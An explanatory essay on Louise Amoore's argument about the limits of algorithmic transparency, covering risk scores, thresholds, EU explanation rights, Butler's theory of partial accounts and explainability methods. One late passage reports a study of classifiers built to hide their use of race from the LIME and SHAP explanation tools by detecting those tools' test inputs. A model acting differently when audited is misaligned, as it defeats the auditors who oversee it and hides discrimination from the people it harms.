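# Louise Amoore on doubt, partial accounts and the limits of algorithmic transparency

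## Who Louise Amoore is and what the demand for transparency asks

Louise Amoore (born 1972) is a British political geographer at Durham University who studies how governments and companies use algorithms to make decisions about people. Many critics of such systems call them "black boxes" and demand that someone open them. Amoore thinks nobody can meet this demand, and in much of her recent work she tries to determine what critics should ask for instead.

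### Her work and the texts

She came to the subject through her work on borders. Her 1998 doctorate, from Newcastle, was on states, firms and the restructuring of work, but by 2006 she was writing about biometric border checks in the "war on terror". Her book *The Politics of Possibility* (2013) traces a change in how states think about security. *Louise Amoore*, the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's profile of her, describes this as a move from calculating statistical probability towards a new kind of "algorithmic possibility". Roughly, officials who once asked how often something had happened began to ask what might happen, however unlikely, and to act on the answer.

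From 2017 to 2023 she also sat on the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The Home Office runs the country's border controls, and during those years she published criticism of how algorithms are used at borders. She now directs the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, which Durham University launched in 2025 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. The grant funds ten years of work with the universities of York, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Duke. Edinburgh's part is a project on high-stakes decisions that combine human judgement with machine input, including military targeting.

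The argument about doubt and transparency appears in two texts. One is Amoore's *Doubt and the Algorithm* (2019), subtitled "On the Partial Accounts of Machine Learning", which was published in the journal *Theory, Culture & Society* (volume 36, issue 6). It began as a lecture in Wisconsin in April 2015. The accepted manuscript of the same article, available free from Durham's repository, has a different title, "Doubtful Algorithms: Of Machine Learning Truths and Partial Accounts".

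The second text is Amoore's book *Cloud Ethics* (2020). Chapter 5, "The Doubtful Algorithm", returns to the article's material, and Chapter 6, "The Unattributable", adds her alternative to transparency. The earlier chapters discuss a surgical robot in a British cancer hospital, the platforms of American intelligence agencies and a mapping tool that Baltimore County police used on protesters. The article and the book both predate ChatGPT, and the systems they discuss mostly recognise, sort and score.

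### What a classifier does

Such systems rely mainly on classifiers, programs that assign each case to a class. A classifier might label an email as spam, a traveller as worth stopping, or an applicant as someone who will not repay. A machine-learning classifier derives its sorting rule from examples, whereas in older software a programmer wrote the rule by hand.

Suppose a lender trains a model on the records of past customers, each labelled with whether the customer repaid. Engineers call such labelled data the ground truth. The training procedure feeds the records through the model, compares each output with its label, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts, so that the next output is a little closer. It repeats this many thousands of times. The trained model then takes a new applicant's record and produces a number between 0 and 1, an estimate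 of the risk that she will not repay. The lender refuses anyone who scores above a threshold it has chosen, say 0.7, so it refuses this applicant, who scores 0.71.

A small model might have a dozen weights, and a loan officer could read the reason for an output of 0.71 off a sheet of paper. In *Doubtful Algorithms*, Amoore is mostly concerned with neural networks, which pass data through several intermediate layers and can have hundreds of millions of weights (the largest models now have far more). No person chose those weights individually. Printing them all would be a complete disclosure in a sense, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

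It therefore helps to distinguish three terms that advocates of opening algorithms to scrutiny often conflate. Transparency is disclosure of how a system works: its code, data, design or use. Explainability is the ability to give people understandable reasons for a model's output. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must answer to others for its conduct and can face consequences.

The lender could publish every weight in its model without helping the applicant understand its decision, which would be transparency without explanation. It could tell her that she was refused because of two missed payments, yet never release any code. It could do both and still not be held to account, if no court or regulator had power over it. A lender can also be held to account without doing either. If it refuses women twice as often as men with the same records, a court may be able to penalise it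 based on the pattern of refusals alone, without examining the model.

### The case for opening the box

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, did much to popularise the term "black box" in this debate with *The Black Box Society* (2015), his book on the firms that rate people, rank search results and run finance. He drew on two meanings of the term, the device that records data on an aircraft and a system whose inputs and outputs can be observed without knowing how one becomes the other. Pasquale was concerned more with power than with mathematics. He argued that companies record people's lives in ever finer detail, while trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements stop those people from finding out how the records are used. He favoured "qualified" transparency, in which a regulator or auditor may see what the public may not, and warned that firms can respond to disclosure rules by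 adding complexity.

In 2017 the New York City Council considered a blunter version, a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of automated systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. It would also have let people submit their own data and see what the system returned. The council dropped both requirements before passing the bill that December, and set up a task force to study the matter instead. Amoore opens her chapter on authorship with the original proposal, as Erin McElroy notes in a review of the book for *Society and Space*.

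In September 2020 Helsinki and Amsterdam took a milder approach than the New York bill, which would have disclosed code. Both cities put public AI registers online, where residents can look up some of the systems their city uses and read what each is for, what data it takes in and how people supervise it. The first entries were fairly mundane (chatbots, parking checks, reports of rubbish in the street). Residents can't use a register to find out why a particular decision went against them, but they can learn that a model may have been involved, which gives them a reason to ask.

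Consumer advocates give the best statement of what all this disclosure is for. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, treats explanation as what makes other rights usable. BEUC cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what a person needs to see depends on the underlying right. Someone with a right to have mistakes corrected must be able to see the mistakes, and someone with a right against discrimination must be able to see which factors went into the decision.

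The lender's applicant may have scored 0.71 because her file contains a stranger's debts, an error she can quickly correct if she finds out about it. Or the model may have marked her down for a postcode that correlates with ethnicity. She couldn't discover this from her own refusal, but an auditor with the inputs and a few thousand decisions could. If the lender blames the company that sold it the model, and the company blames the data, nobody can establish who is responsible without a record of who picked the labels and who set the threshold. BEUC adds that firms have a reason to avoid indefensible criteria if they expect to have to explain them.

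This is a strong case, and it requires less than the image of an opened box suggests, because none of these uses needs a complete account of the model. The applicant needs to know about the stranger's debts, but doesn't need an explanation of the other few hundred million weights. The most important question in what follows is probably whether Amoore's argument applies to this limited demand or only to the demand for a complete account.

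### What European law now requires

Two European Union laws now contain the demand for transparency. The older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years nobody knew exactly how much information that phrase entitled people to.

The answer came out of a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile operator refused the contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet, to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had said, in essence, only that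 certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", and it argued that its trade secrets excused it from saying more. In October 2019 a federal court found this explanation inadequate. The company told CK nothing further, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and she sued again.

The Viennese court that heard the new case asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of other scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

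According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The company might tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

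So the Court has already dropped the crudest form of the demand. It requires an explanation and regards raw disclosure as a poor substitute, which puts it closer to Amoore than the drafters of the New York bill were. But the expert's list presupposes a scorecard, with a one-page formula and a value for every factor. CK's case shows what the right can achieve with such a system. It is much less clear what "the procedure and principles actually applied" would look like for a neural network at a border.

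The second source is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. It can therefore apply when a human official signs the decision and the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions may not. The systems covered are listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes law enforcement, migration, hiring and access to essential services. According to the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 86*, people whom such a decision significantly affects, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. EU or national law can also make exceptions, which could matter a good deal for the border and security systems that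 Amoore studies.

On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although many people believe that the EU postponed everything to do with high-risk systems this summer. The EU did postpone nearly all of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and its date did not change.

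But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out that the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that the list exists. The lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect. Both readings seem defensible.

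The Omnibus also has a transition rule for older systems. Read literally, it means that if a high-risk system is already on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act will bind its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that leaves its old model unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. For now, the GDPR and the ruling that CK won provide a stronger legal basis for seeking one.

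### Amoore's thesis

Amoore disputes the assumption behind these demands, that a full account of the decision exists somewhere inside the system and that secrecy or complexity keeps people from it. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than critics suppose, since, as she points out, computer scientists openly publish most algorithms in journals, often years before anyone sells them. But disclosure cannot provide a complete account. On page 8 of *Cloud Ethics*, which McElroy quotes in *Society and Space*, Amoore starts from the "opacity, partiality, and illegibility" of every account, human or algorithmic. Following the philosopher Judith Butler, she argues that people cannot fully explain themselves, so putting a responsible human behind the machine would not complete the account. Nor would reading the source code, because the making of an algorithm extends to the data that accumulate about people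 and the ways institutions use the result. She still wants to hold algorithms to account, by examining the conditions in which they arise and operate, bringing back the doubts that a single score conceals, and protecting whatever about people no model can assign to them in advance.

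## How a model turns many doubts into one decision

Amoore accepts that a risk model works with uncertainty from beginning to end. She asks how a border officer or a loan clerk still receives a result that looks settled. To answer, she follows the data from the first label to the final action.

### From labels to an action

People and institutions make the labels known as "ground truth", although the name suggests a plain record of fact. In Amoore's example of police facial recognition, outsourced workers label the images through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Other systems use no human labels and instead group raw data into clusters, so the algorithm itself defines what is normal.

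The label a model is trained to predict can differ widely from the fact it stands for. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a tool that helps child-protection workers in a Colorado county decide which reports to investigate. Its designers trained it on about 500,000 past referrals to predict whether the agency would take a child into foster care within two years. Foster placement is a reasonable sign of danger, but it is also the agency's own decision, so the model partly predicts what the agency will do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a similar problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts. Studies often measure reoffending by rearrest or reconviction, which miss unreported crimes and vary with police resources.

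Amoore writes that once a model trained on such labels has produced a score for an institution to act on, the decision is "beyond doubt". She means that the doubts don't reach the person who acts, even though a score of 0.71 leaves room for error. Uncertain labels, discarded settings and near-equal alternatives all went into the 0.71, but the official gets only the number.

The model's standard of truth also protects the score from challenge. If a court's model rates a man likely to reoffend and he never does, he can say the prediction was false. The model's makers can reply that his record did resemble those of past reoffenders, and that the score measured only this resemblance.

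This is why she thinks critics achieve too little by pointing out errors. When a system leads to a wrongful detention, engineers can use the mistake to adjust the weights of the next version. Amoore (2022) extends the argument to policy in *Machine learning political orders*. She says governments increasingly start from a target output, such as a cap on immigration, and work back to the weights that will produce it. They can then treat any failure as a distance from the target and keep adjusting the weights.

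This is too strong as a general claim. Engineers can only learn from errors they find out about, and many decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. The lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. An institution can repeat this kind of mistake for years without its model improving.

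Errors can matter in court, too. One of Amoore's cases concerns a man named Bridges, whose face South Wales Police scanned while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. An expert testified that such systems make more errors with women and people from ethnic minorities, and that changing the threshold can make the system especially sensitive to some groups. The Court of Appeal found for Bridges in 2020. Amoore replies that police can keep running trials and adjusting the system indefinitely. She does have a point, because a more accurate scanner would still scan protesters, and improving its error rate wouldn't settle whether police should do that.

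In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, challenged a Home Office algorithm that sorted visa applicants into high, medium and low risk, partly by nationality. The Home Office stopped using the nationality data. Amoore argues that even without such data, a machine-learning model can rebuild the same suspicion from travel history, family ties or time spent abroad. She is right that a model can do this, but she doesn't give the refusal rates from before and after the change that would show whether the Home Office's algorithm did.

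### Inside a border laboratory

Amoore draws much of her picture of how designers work from interviews with people who build neural networks for border and immigration control. One of them told her that he "plays with" his networks. He built his model from past travel and immigration records, and would take it to the uniformed border operations team in the adjoining building to test it against a set of target outputs. The designers changed weights in one of the intermediate, or hidden, layers and watched whether the risk scores moved closer to the target.

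In a public conversation with the legal scholar Fleur Johns, Amoore recalls that this team used the word "bias" approvingly. They meant giving some signals more weight than others, which a network must do to produce anything useful. She concludes that nobody will ever be able to call an algorithm completely fair. This seems to confuse two meanings of "bias", because a network can weight signals unequally without refusing one ethnic group more often than another with the same records.

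The interviews are good evidence of how these designers understood their work. The designers treated the model as something to adjust until it was useful, and border officers helped test it, which no one could learn from the finished code. The interviews can't show how often changing a weight altered what happened to a traveller, or whether other teams work the same way. Amoore reports no error rates or count of changed decisions.

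Software normally adjusts a model's weights through backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. Amoore acknowledges in a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Why Machine Learning is Political with Louise Amoore*, that the idea of a human adjusting the weights is "not fully the case now". People more often choose the data, the target and the threshold. She has heard data scientists and their clients argue over what a model should do, and those arguments probably matter more than anyone's adjustments to a hidden layer.

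### One traveller, two weights

An invented model, small enough to work out by hand, shows how much can depend on a weight. It takes two measurements of a traveller, a and b (say, how unusual her route is and how late she booked), and calculates:

z = −2 + 1.5a + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The weight on a is 1.5 and the weight on b is 1. The −2 keeps most scores low, and the second formula converts any z into a score between 0 and 1. A traveller with a = 1 and b = 1 has a z of 0.5 and a score of 0.62, so officers stop her if the threshold is 0.6. If the designers then retrain the model on another year's records, the weight on a might fall to 1.3. Nothing about her has changed, but her z is now 0.3 and her score is 0.57, so officers let her through.

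Amoore writes that a small change in the weighting will transform the output and, therefore, the decision. That is true of this traveller because she is close to the threshold. Someone with a = 2 and b = 2 scores 0.95 under the old weight and 0.93 under the new one, and officers stop him either way. The charge of arbitrariness is therefore strong for people near the threshold but much weaker for everyone else.

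A man with a = 0 and b = 2.5 also scores 0.62, but the weight on a doesn't affect his score, so officers would stop him under both versions. An officer who sees 0.62 on a screen can't tell his case from the woman's.

The threshold matters at least as much. Suppose 10,000 travellers arrive and the border force wants to stop 10 of them. One threshold catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990, or about 200 people. Officers then make 208 stops, and under 4% of them are correct. A stricter threshold catches 5 and wrongly flags 0.5%, or about 50 people. Officers then make 55 stops and are right in 9% of them, but they miss half the people they were looking for.

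A score isn't necessarily a probability. If 0.62 meant a 62% chance of being a real target, most of the people above the threshold would be real targets, and in these figures most aren't. Statisticians call a model calibrated when its scores match how often the predicted outcome happens. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of court risk tools report whether the tools are calibrated.

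Which setting is better depends on how bad it is to miss three targets compared with stopping 150 more innocent people. Mathematics can't settle that, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of threshold as normative. The choice can also depend on staffing. Amoore quotes the engineers Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman, who describe a trade-off between finding everything unusual and getting alarms "at a rate for which you can handle making a response". A border post with enough officers for 60 interviews will end up with something like the stricter setting, no matter how dangerous the people it misses are.

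### Must the output be a single number?

Besides saying that a score hides things, Amoore writes that the computational structure of a neural network "dictates" a single output between 0 and 1. This is wrong as a statement about machine learning. A network that recognises animals returns a value for each animal on its list, and a model that predicts waiting times returns a number of days.

Designers can also make a model report its uncertainty, for example by training several versions on different samples of the records and measuring how far their answers differ. If every weight on a between 1.3 and 1.7 fitted the records about equally well, the woman's score would range from 0.57 to 0.67, on both sides of the threshold. The model could then abstain, passing the case to an officer without a recommendation. Amoore comes close to this idea when she imagines a biometric system reporting that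 in 14% of cases the lighting is too poor for it to read a face.

So institutions choose to work with one number, and they also choose the threshold. Amoore partly acknowledges this when she tells Johns that, for a facial-recognition output of 0.67, "a debate has to have taken place" about where the threshold should be.

Much of Amoore's argument still holds after the correction, although it becomes more about decisions than about neural networks. However many numbers a model returns, officers either stop a traveller or they don't. Judges and loan officers discarded alternatives long before they had computers. A model lets an institution do this thousands of times a day and makes the result look like a measurement.

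A reported range also covers only some of the doubt. It shows how much versions of a model disagree when trained on the same labels. If officers used to stop one nationality far more often than others, ten models trained on their records may agree closely, and the narrow range will look reassuring. An interval around a foster-care prediction also leaves out any doubt about whether foster care was the right thing to predict.

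Even when a tool displays its uncertainty, people may not use it. The Colorado tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 and showed the corresponding probability of removal in the corner of the screen. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance, and the top score of 20 meant only 48%. According to Grimon and Mills, the workers appear to have discussed only the score.

### The human in the loop

Governments and companies often answer worries about automation by promising that a person will make the final decision. Amoore calls this "human in the loop" an "impossible figure". An officer who questions someone in the street after a facial-recognition match can't see the weights and thresholds that produced the match, so he can't consider the doubts in them.

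In her conversation with Johns, Amoore adds that the human isn't independent of the machine. A police model that advises on whether to keep a suspect in custody already contains many thousands of past custody decisions. Working with a machine also changes how people see their own part in a decision. Surgeons she interviewed included the robot when they said "we". She also asks which humans the phrase refers to, since "the human" has usually meant a very small part of humanity, as the feminist scholar Donna Haraway argued decades ago.

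Grimon and Mills offer the best test of this because they gave people a score without explaining it. For 17 months from November 2020, their randomised trial of 4,681 children let social workers see the Colorado tool's score for some families and not for others. Teams of about five heard the new allegation, could look at the score where available, and then agreed on whether to send an investigator. They consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could, but did not follow it mechanically, and having the tool did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often.

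Children whose teams could see the score still did better. They had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although that result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of harm, built from hospital records, also improved slightly (p = 0.046). This is probably because the workers had information about the current allegation, while the model summarised only the family's history. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score helped teams concentrate on what had changed in the family. The gains were greatest in complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure.

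So people can make good use of a score without examining the model's weights. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges, too, often override risk tools, and they find no evidence of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, decisions followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time and error rates did not change significantly, though Grimon and Mills note that the trial involved only one judge. But human doubt has its own problems. When judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

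It's unclear how much of this applies at a border. The Colorado tool was a form of logistic regression, and most court tools are also simple statistical models, whereas Amoore is writing about neural networks. A team of five in a morning meeting is also in a very different position from an officer with a queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that having a person approve each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping" when there are too many to review.

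The trial also measured whether decisions improved, not whether anyone could answer for the score. The workers knew what kinds of data went into it, but nobody had told them why a particular child scored 17, so they couldn't have explained it to a parent. Amoore is wrong that the human can "never" engage usefully with a model's doubts, though she is right that a human's presence guarantees very little.

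### What changes with generative AI

Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024), in *A world model*, revise much of this picture for generative AI, the systems that produce text and images. Engineers train a classifier to match records with labels, but they first train a language model on huge amounts of unlabelled text, from which it learns to estimate how likely each possible next word is. Nobody labels the right answers at this stage, so there is no ground truth in the older sense. The model uses its estimates to pick a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can therefore produce a fluent falsehood while doing exactly what its training rewarded. A user can also give it a new task in a written prompt, without collecting labelled data.

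This makes removing an input a less promising way to fix a system. Amoore and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then the words "Marie Curie was". It answered that she was Polish. Its training data very probably included that fact, but the model picked up from the examples, without being told, that it should give a nationality. If a government deletes the nationality column from its asylum files, a language model may still sort people by nationality.

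A language model can also output several options instead of a single score. In a demonstration video by the American software company Palantir, a military operator monitoring Eastern Europe receives an alert and asks a language model for three courses of action. The model's options are to use an air asset, long-range artillery or a tactical team. Amoore and colleagues argue that the list excludes alternatives much as a single score does, because none of the three options is to de-escalate or review the evidence.

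But the operator had asked for three ways "to target this enemy equipment". That request ruled out de-escalation before the model computed anything, and a different request might well have led the model to suggest it. The video is also an advertisement, so it is poor evidence of what soldiers do with such a system. At most, the example shows that a prompt can now partly serve the purpose of a threshold, by settling in advance which possibilities anyone will consider. An auditor can look up a threshold, but to find out what a prompt excluded, she would need a log of the exact wording and would have to try other wordings on a model that may answer differently each time.

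## Why Amoore thinks no one can give a full account

Amoore would say that an auditor who had every label, weight and prompt behind a decision still lacked a full account of it. Her reason comes from a theory about people that Judith Butler developed in the early 2000s, which Amoore extends to algorithms.

### Butler on the gaps in a life story

In *An Account of Oneself*, the first chapter of *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2005), Butler starts from a scene in which one person asks another whether she caused some harm and, if so, why. To answer, the second person has to tell a story in which she may be the cause of the harm. Nietzsche thought such stories began in fear of punishment. Butler replies that people also ask because they want to understand, and that the person asked can refuse to answer. Refusing still tells the questioner something, perhaps that he has no right to know.

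Suppose a man's sister asks why he never lends money, and he says that a friend once failed to repay him. Many people go on lending after that happens, and he struggles to say why he didn't. His parents shaped his attitude to trust before he could remember anything. He calls himself "careful" rather than "mean", but he didn't invent those words or the standards behind them. He would also tell the story differently to a bank than to his sister. Butler adds a gap that is harder to pin down. Other people see and affect the man's body, and no story he tells can fully cover that exposure.

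Butler denies that people who are opaque to themselves may therefore ignore their obligations. The same relations that made them opaque are the ones in which they owe things to others, so the opacity may itself sustain some of their most important ethical bonds. The claim that opacity doesn't cancel responsibility is easy to accept. If the man breaks his sister's window, he owes her a new one whether or not he can trace his temper to his childhood. The further claim, that opacity supports responsibility, is weaker. Butler says only that it "may well follow", and two things can have the same source without one supporting the other.

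An earlier essay version, Butler's *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2001), is clearer about what follows in practice. Butler writes that people who know they can't fully explain themselves should be patient with others who can't either, and stop demanding perfect coherence from them. But Butler also says that political and personal life require judgements, and expects to go on making them.

Amoore combines this with Donna Haraway's idea of "partial perspective". Haraway argues that every observer sees from a particular position, and that knowledge becomes more objective when observers acknowledge theirs. Amoore uses "partial" in both Butler's sense of incomplete and Haraway's sense of seen from a particular position.

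### From people to algorithms

Amoore doesn't set out her extension of Butler as a formal argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Relations and norms that people did not choose have formed them, so they can't fully account for themselves.
2. The designer or officer whom critics want to find behind the machine is one of these people, and can't complete the account either.
3. Relations form algorithms too. A border model gets its weights from past travellers' records, other people's labels and a set of target outputs, and its designers adjust it again after trying it out with officers.
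4. The decision therefore did not begin in the source code, and no single person is its author.
5. Opening the model can't produce the complete account that the image of a black box promises.
6. People can still ask for partial accounts of how the algorithm came about and how it operates, and ethics should start from those.

On this view algorithms don't create a new problem of opacity. They draw attention to one that people already had.

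John Zerilli and colleagues, cited in Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), also observe that human decision-makers can be as mysterious as software. When a hiring committee reports that a candidate's references were unconvincing, nobody demands to know what happened in the members' brains. Zerilli and colleagues take this as a reason to ask algorithms for less than full transparency, whereas Amoore takes it as a reason to question the whole idea of transparency. The opacity of people is not enough on its own to support her conclusion.

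### Source code and its authors

Part of that argument is in Chapter 3 of *Cloud Ethics*, where Amoore uses Michel Foucault's essay "What Is an Author?" and Jacques Derrida's view that writing always escapes its writer. In a forum of reviews to which Amoore replied, the geographer Andrew Dwyer explains her conclusion that nobody can treat the source code as the origin of what an algorithm does. The author's intention can't settle what the algorithm does either, because it keeps changing with new data and users. Her article similarly argues that design choices, such as how sensitive a model should be, come from a mixture of designers, security officers, training data and classifiers, never from "a clearly identifiable human".

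However, another reviewer, Till Straube, mentions that Git, a program many software teams use to track changes, has a command called "blame" that shows who last edited each line of code. So software often has better records of authorship than a novel does. These records can't show why a trained model gave a particular output, since nobody typed in the weights. Amoore is right that the programmers' intentions don't determine what the model does. But responsibility rarely depends on finding a single author. A court can hold a carmaker liable for a faulty brake even if the company can't name the one person behind it.

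Pip Thornton, another reviewer, thinks that capital has taken the author's place, and wants critics to focus on the big technology companies. Amoore accepts that she doesn't look mainly to them for accountability. When Amazon suspended police use of its facial-recognition software, she says, people should first have asked which other forms of recognition would spread behind this appearance of accountability. That is a good question, but people can ask it and still hold Amazon to account.

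### Can a classifier answer for itself?

Butler's argument is about someone who can hear a question. The man who won't lend money can feel ashamed, refuse to answer, or help his sister next time, but a classifier can do none of these things. Its opacity also differs from his in a way that matters for Amoore's conclusion. Engineers who have kept their data can retrain a model without one set of records, or rerun it with one input changed, as often as they like, whereas nobody can raise the man again with different parents to see whether he turns out generous.

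Amoore would resist this contrast. She draws on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who argues that cognition extends well beyond human thought, and says that the difficulty of giving an account must extend to other beings and devices. A better reply would drop that claim and treat the border force as the one giving the account. The model is then part of what formed the border force's decision, much as upbringing and norms formed the man's. An official who says "the system flagged you" gives an account with a gap in it, and in Butler's view the gap is no excuse. Amoore concludes that algorithms "cannot be rendered accountable as such", but this reading makes Butler more useful to people who want accountability than that conclusion suggests.

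Straube has a related complaint, that Amoore's idea of algorithmic embodiment is vague. Amoore writes that doubt is "felt, lived, and sensed" as an algorithm learns, and Straube asks what body she has in mind. Amoore could reply that an algorithm always runs on particular machines and data and among particular people, such as the surgeons who operate with a robot, and that these people feel the doubt. One of her examples is an analyst who suspects that a model is "overfitting", meaning that it has learned quirks of its training data that won't recur elsewhere. Her argument about partial accounts doesn't require the algorithm to feel anything, so she would lose little by dropping the phrase.

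The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi gives a different reason for doubting that deep learning can be made fully intelligible. In *Beyond Human* (2021), she argues that deep learning's many-layered networks build their own features from data and needn't use concepts that people have. An explanation has to re-present the networks' operations to a human mind, but Fazi argues that the two lack a common measure, which she calls "incommensurability", a term from the philosophy of science. If Fazi is right, Amoore's conclusion about full explanation still stands, but her argument no longer supports it, because the machine's opacity is different from the human kind.

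### An explanation good enough for a purpose

Most people who ask for an explanation don't want a full one. For Vaassen, a system is transparent to someone to the extent that she can grasp what causes its outcomes. Roughly, a cause is anything that would change the outcome, or its likelihood, if it changed while the other causes stayed the same. A job applicant can therefore learn that weak references counted against her without knowing how the software represents references. An explanation that her application activated one numbered node, which activated a second and inhibited a third, might be true but would be no use to her.

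Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job from a questionnaire. It is fair and more reliable than any human committee, and rejected candidates can ask for a decision without AI. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student can't tell whether to work for better grades or apply for an exchange abroad. Vaassen thinks this undermines the student's autonomy, her ability to shape her life through her own plans. To plan, she needs only the patterns that hold across most cases, such as whether candidates without a degree ever succeed. Testers can look for those patterns by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the model's inner workings.

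So the student may still get everything she needs even if a complete account is impossible. The EU's top court suggested something similar in CK's case.

Amoore's best reply is that somebody has to choose the purpose. If officials tell a traveller to fly direct and book earlier, she learns how to get past the model, but this doesn't help her question whether the border force should treat late bookers as suspects. If her nationality raised her score, the advice may be useless. Vaassen's standard is therefore more useful for planning than for protest. Amoore similarly calls the public AI registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam important but insufficient.

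### The threat centaur

An explanation can also make it easier to act without asking more questions. Amoore describes a pitch to government departments by Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company. Its "threat centaur" searches the web for events like terrorist attacks, political protests and civil unrest, and sends alerts. It combines rules based on "human intuition" with machine learning, whose ground truth comes from threat lists the company trusts. It provides "a human readable motivation" along with each judgement that an event is critical.

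Suppose the motivation for an alert is that a protest organiser's web address appears on a trusted list. An analyst can read this in a second and pass the alert on. It may be the correct cause in Vaassen's sense, if there would have been no alert without it. But the list itself is open to doubt, because someone put the address on it using evidence the analyst hasn't seen, and someone decided that protests belonged in the same feed as terrorist attacks. The explanation gives the analyst a reason to act on the alert but no particular reason to check the list.

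If the aim is to find mistakes, the explanation is also addressed to the wrong person. The organiser might know that the address changed hands last year, but never sees the alert. Butler's attention to who asks and who answers helps more here than the general claim that all accounts are incomplete. Amoore's evidence is a sales pitch, so it can't show how analysts really behave. Recorded Future could also improve such an explanation by linking it to the evidence for the list entry, and its customers could let the organiser contest it.

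### What explanation methods compute

Researchers have developed methods that generate reasons like this automatically. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one output. LIME, a well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simpler model that imitates the original on similar cases. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. LIME might pick out sneezing and a headache as evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

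Another method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The invented border model with z = −2 + 1.5a + b is small enough to show how this works. A traveller with an unusual route (a = 1) and a late booking (b = 1) scores 0.62. Someone with zero on both scores 0.12. The route alone would raise that to 0.38, and the late booking alone to 0.27. The method averages what each input adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

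route: ½ × [(0.38 − 0.12) + (0.62 − 0.27)] ≈ 0.31

booking: ½ × [(0.27 − 0.12) + (0.62 − 0.38)] ≈ 0.20

Apart from rounding, the two shares add up to the whole difference of 0.50, and an officer would conclude that the route mattered most. But the software could instead compare her with someone who took the same route and booked early (a = 1, b = 0). The route then gets no credit, and the late booking gets all of the remaining 0.24. Both calculations are correct, but they use different comparisons, which makes each a very literal case of Haraway's partial perspective. The officer can't tell which comparison he is looking at unless the screen names it.

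Attribution methods can also mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. They built classifiers that used race to decide real cases but switched to harmless inputs when they detected the artificial cases these methods generate. The explanations often failed to reveal the role of race. Vaassen accepts that a simplified explanation may leave out what drove a decision, but replies that every explanation leaves out detail. Vaassen thinks the important question is whether a method reliably gets the right answer where people use it, and that researchers have to test this case by case.

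### What researchers find inside a network

Interpretability researchers instead look inside the model and try to work out what each neuron (a unit that computes one number from its inputs) responds to. Some neurons respond to one kind of feature. *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, studies neurons in an image-recognition network that each respond to curves facing a particular way. Other neurons respond to unrelated concepts. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes a neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

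The curve detectors are evidence against the view that neural networks are wholly illegible. They narrow the gap that Fazi describes, because people can name some of what a network has learned, but they don't close it. Other neurons are hard to describe simply, and people who knew what each neuron does would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce one decision.

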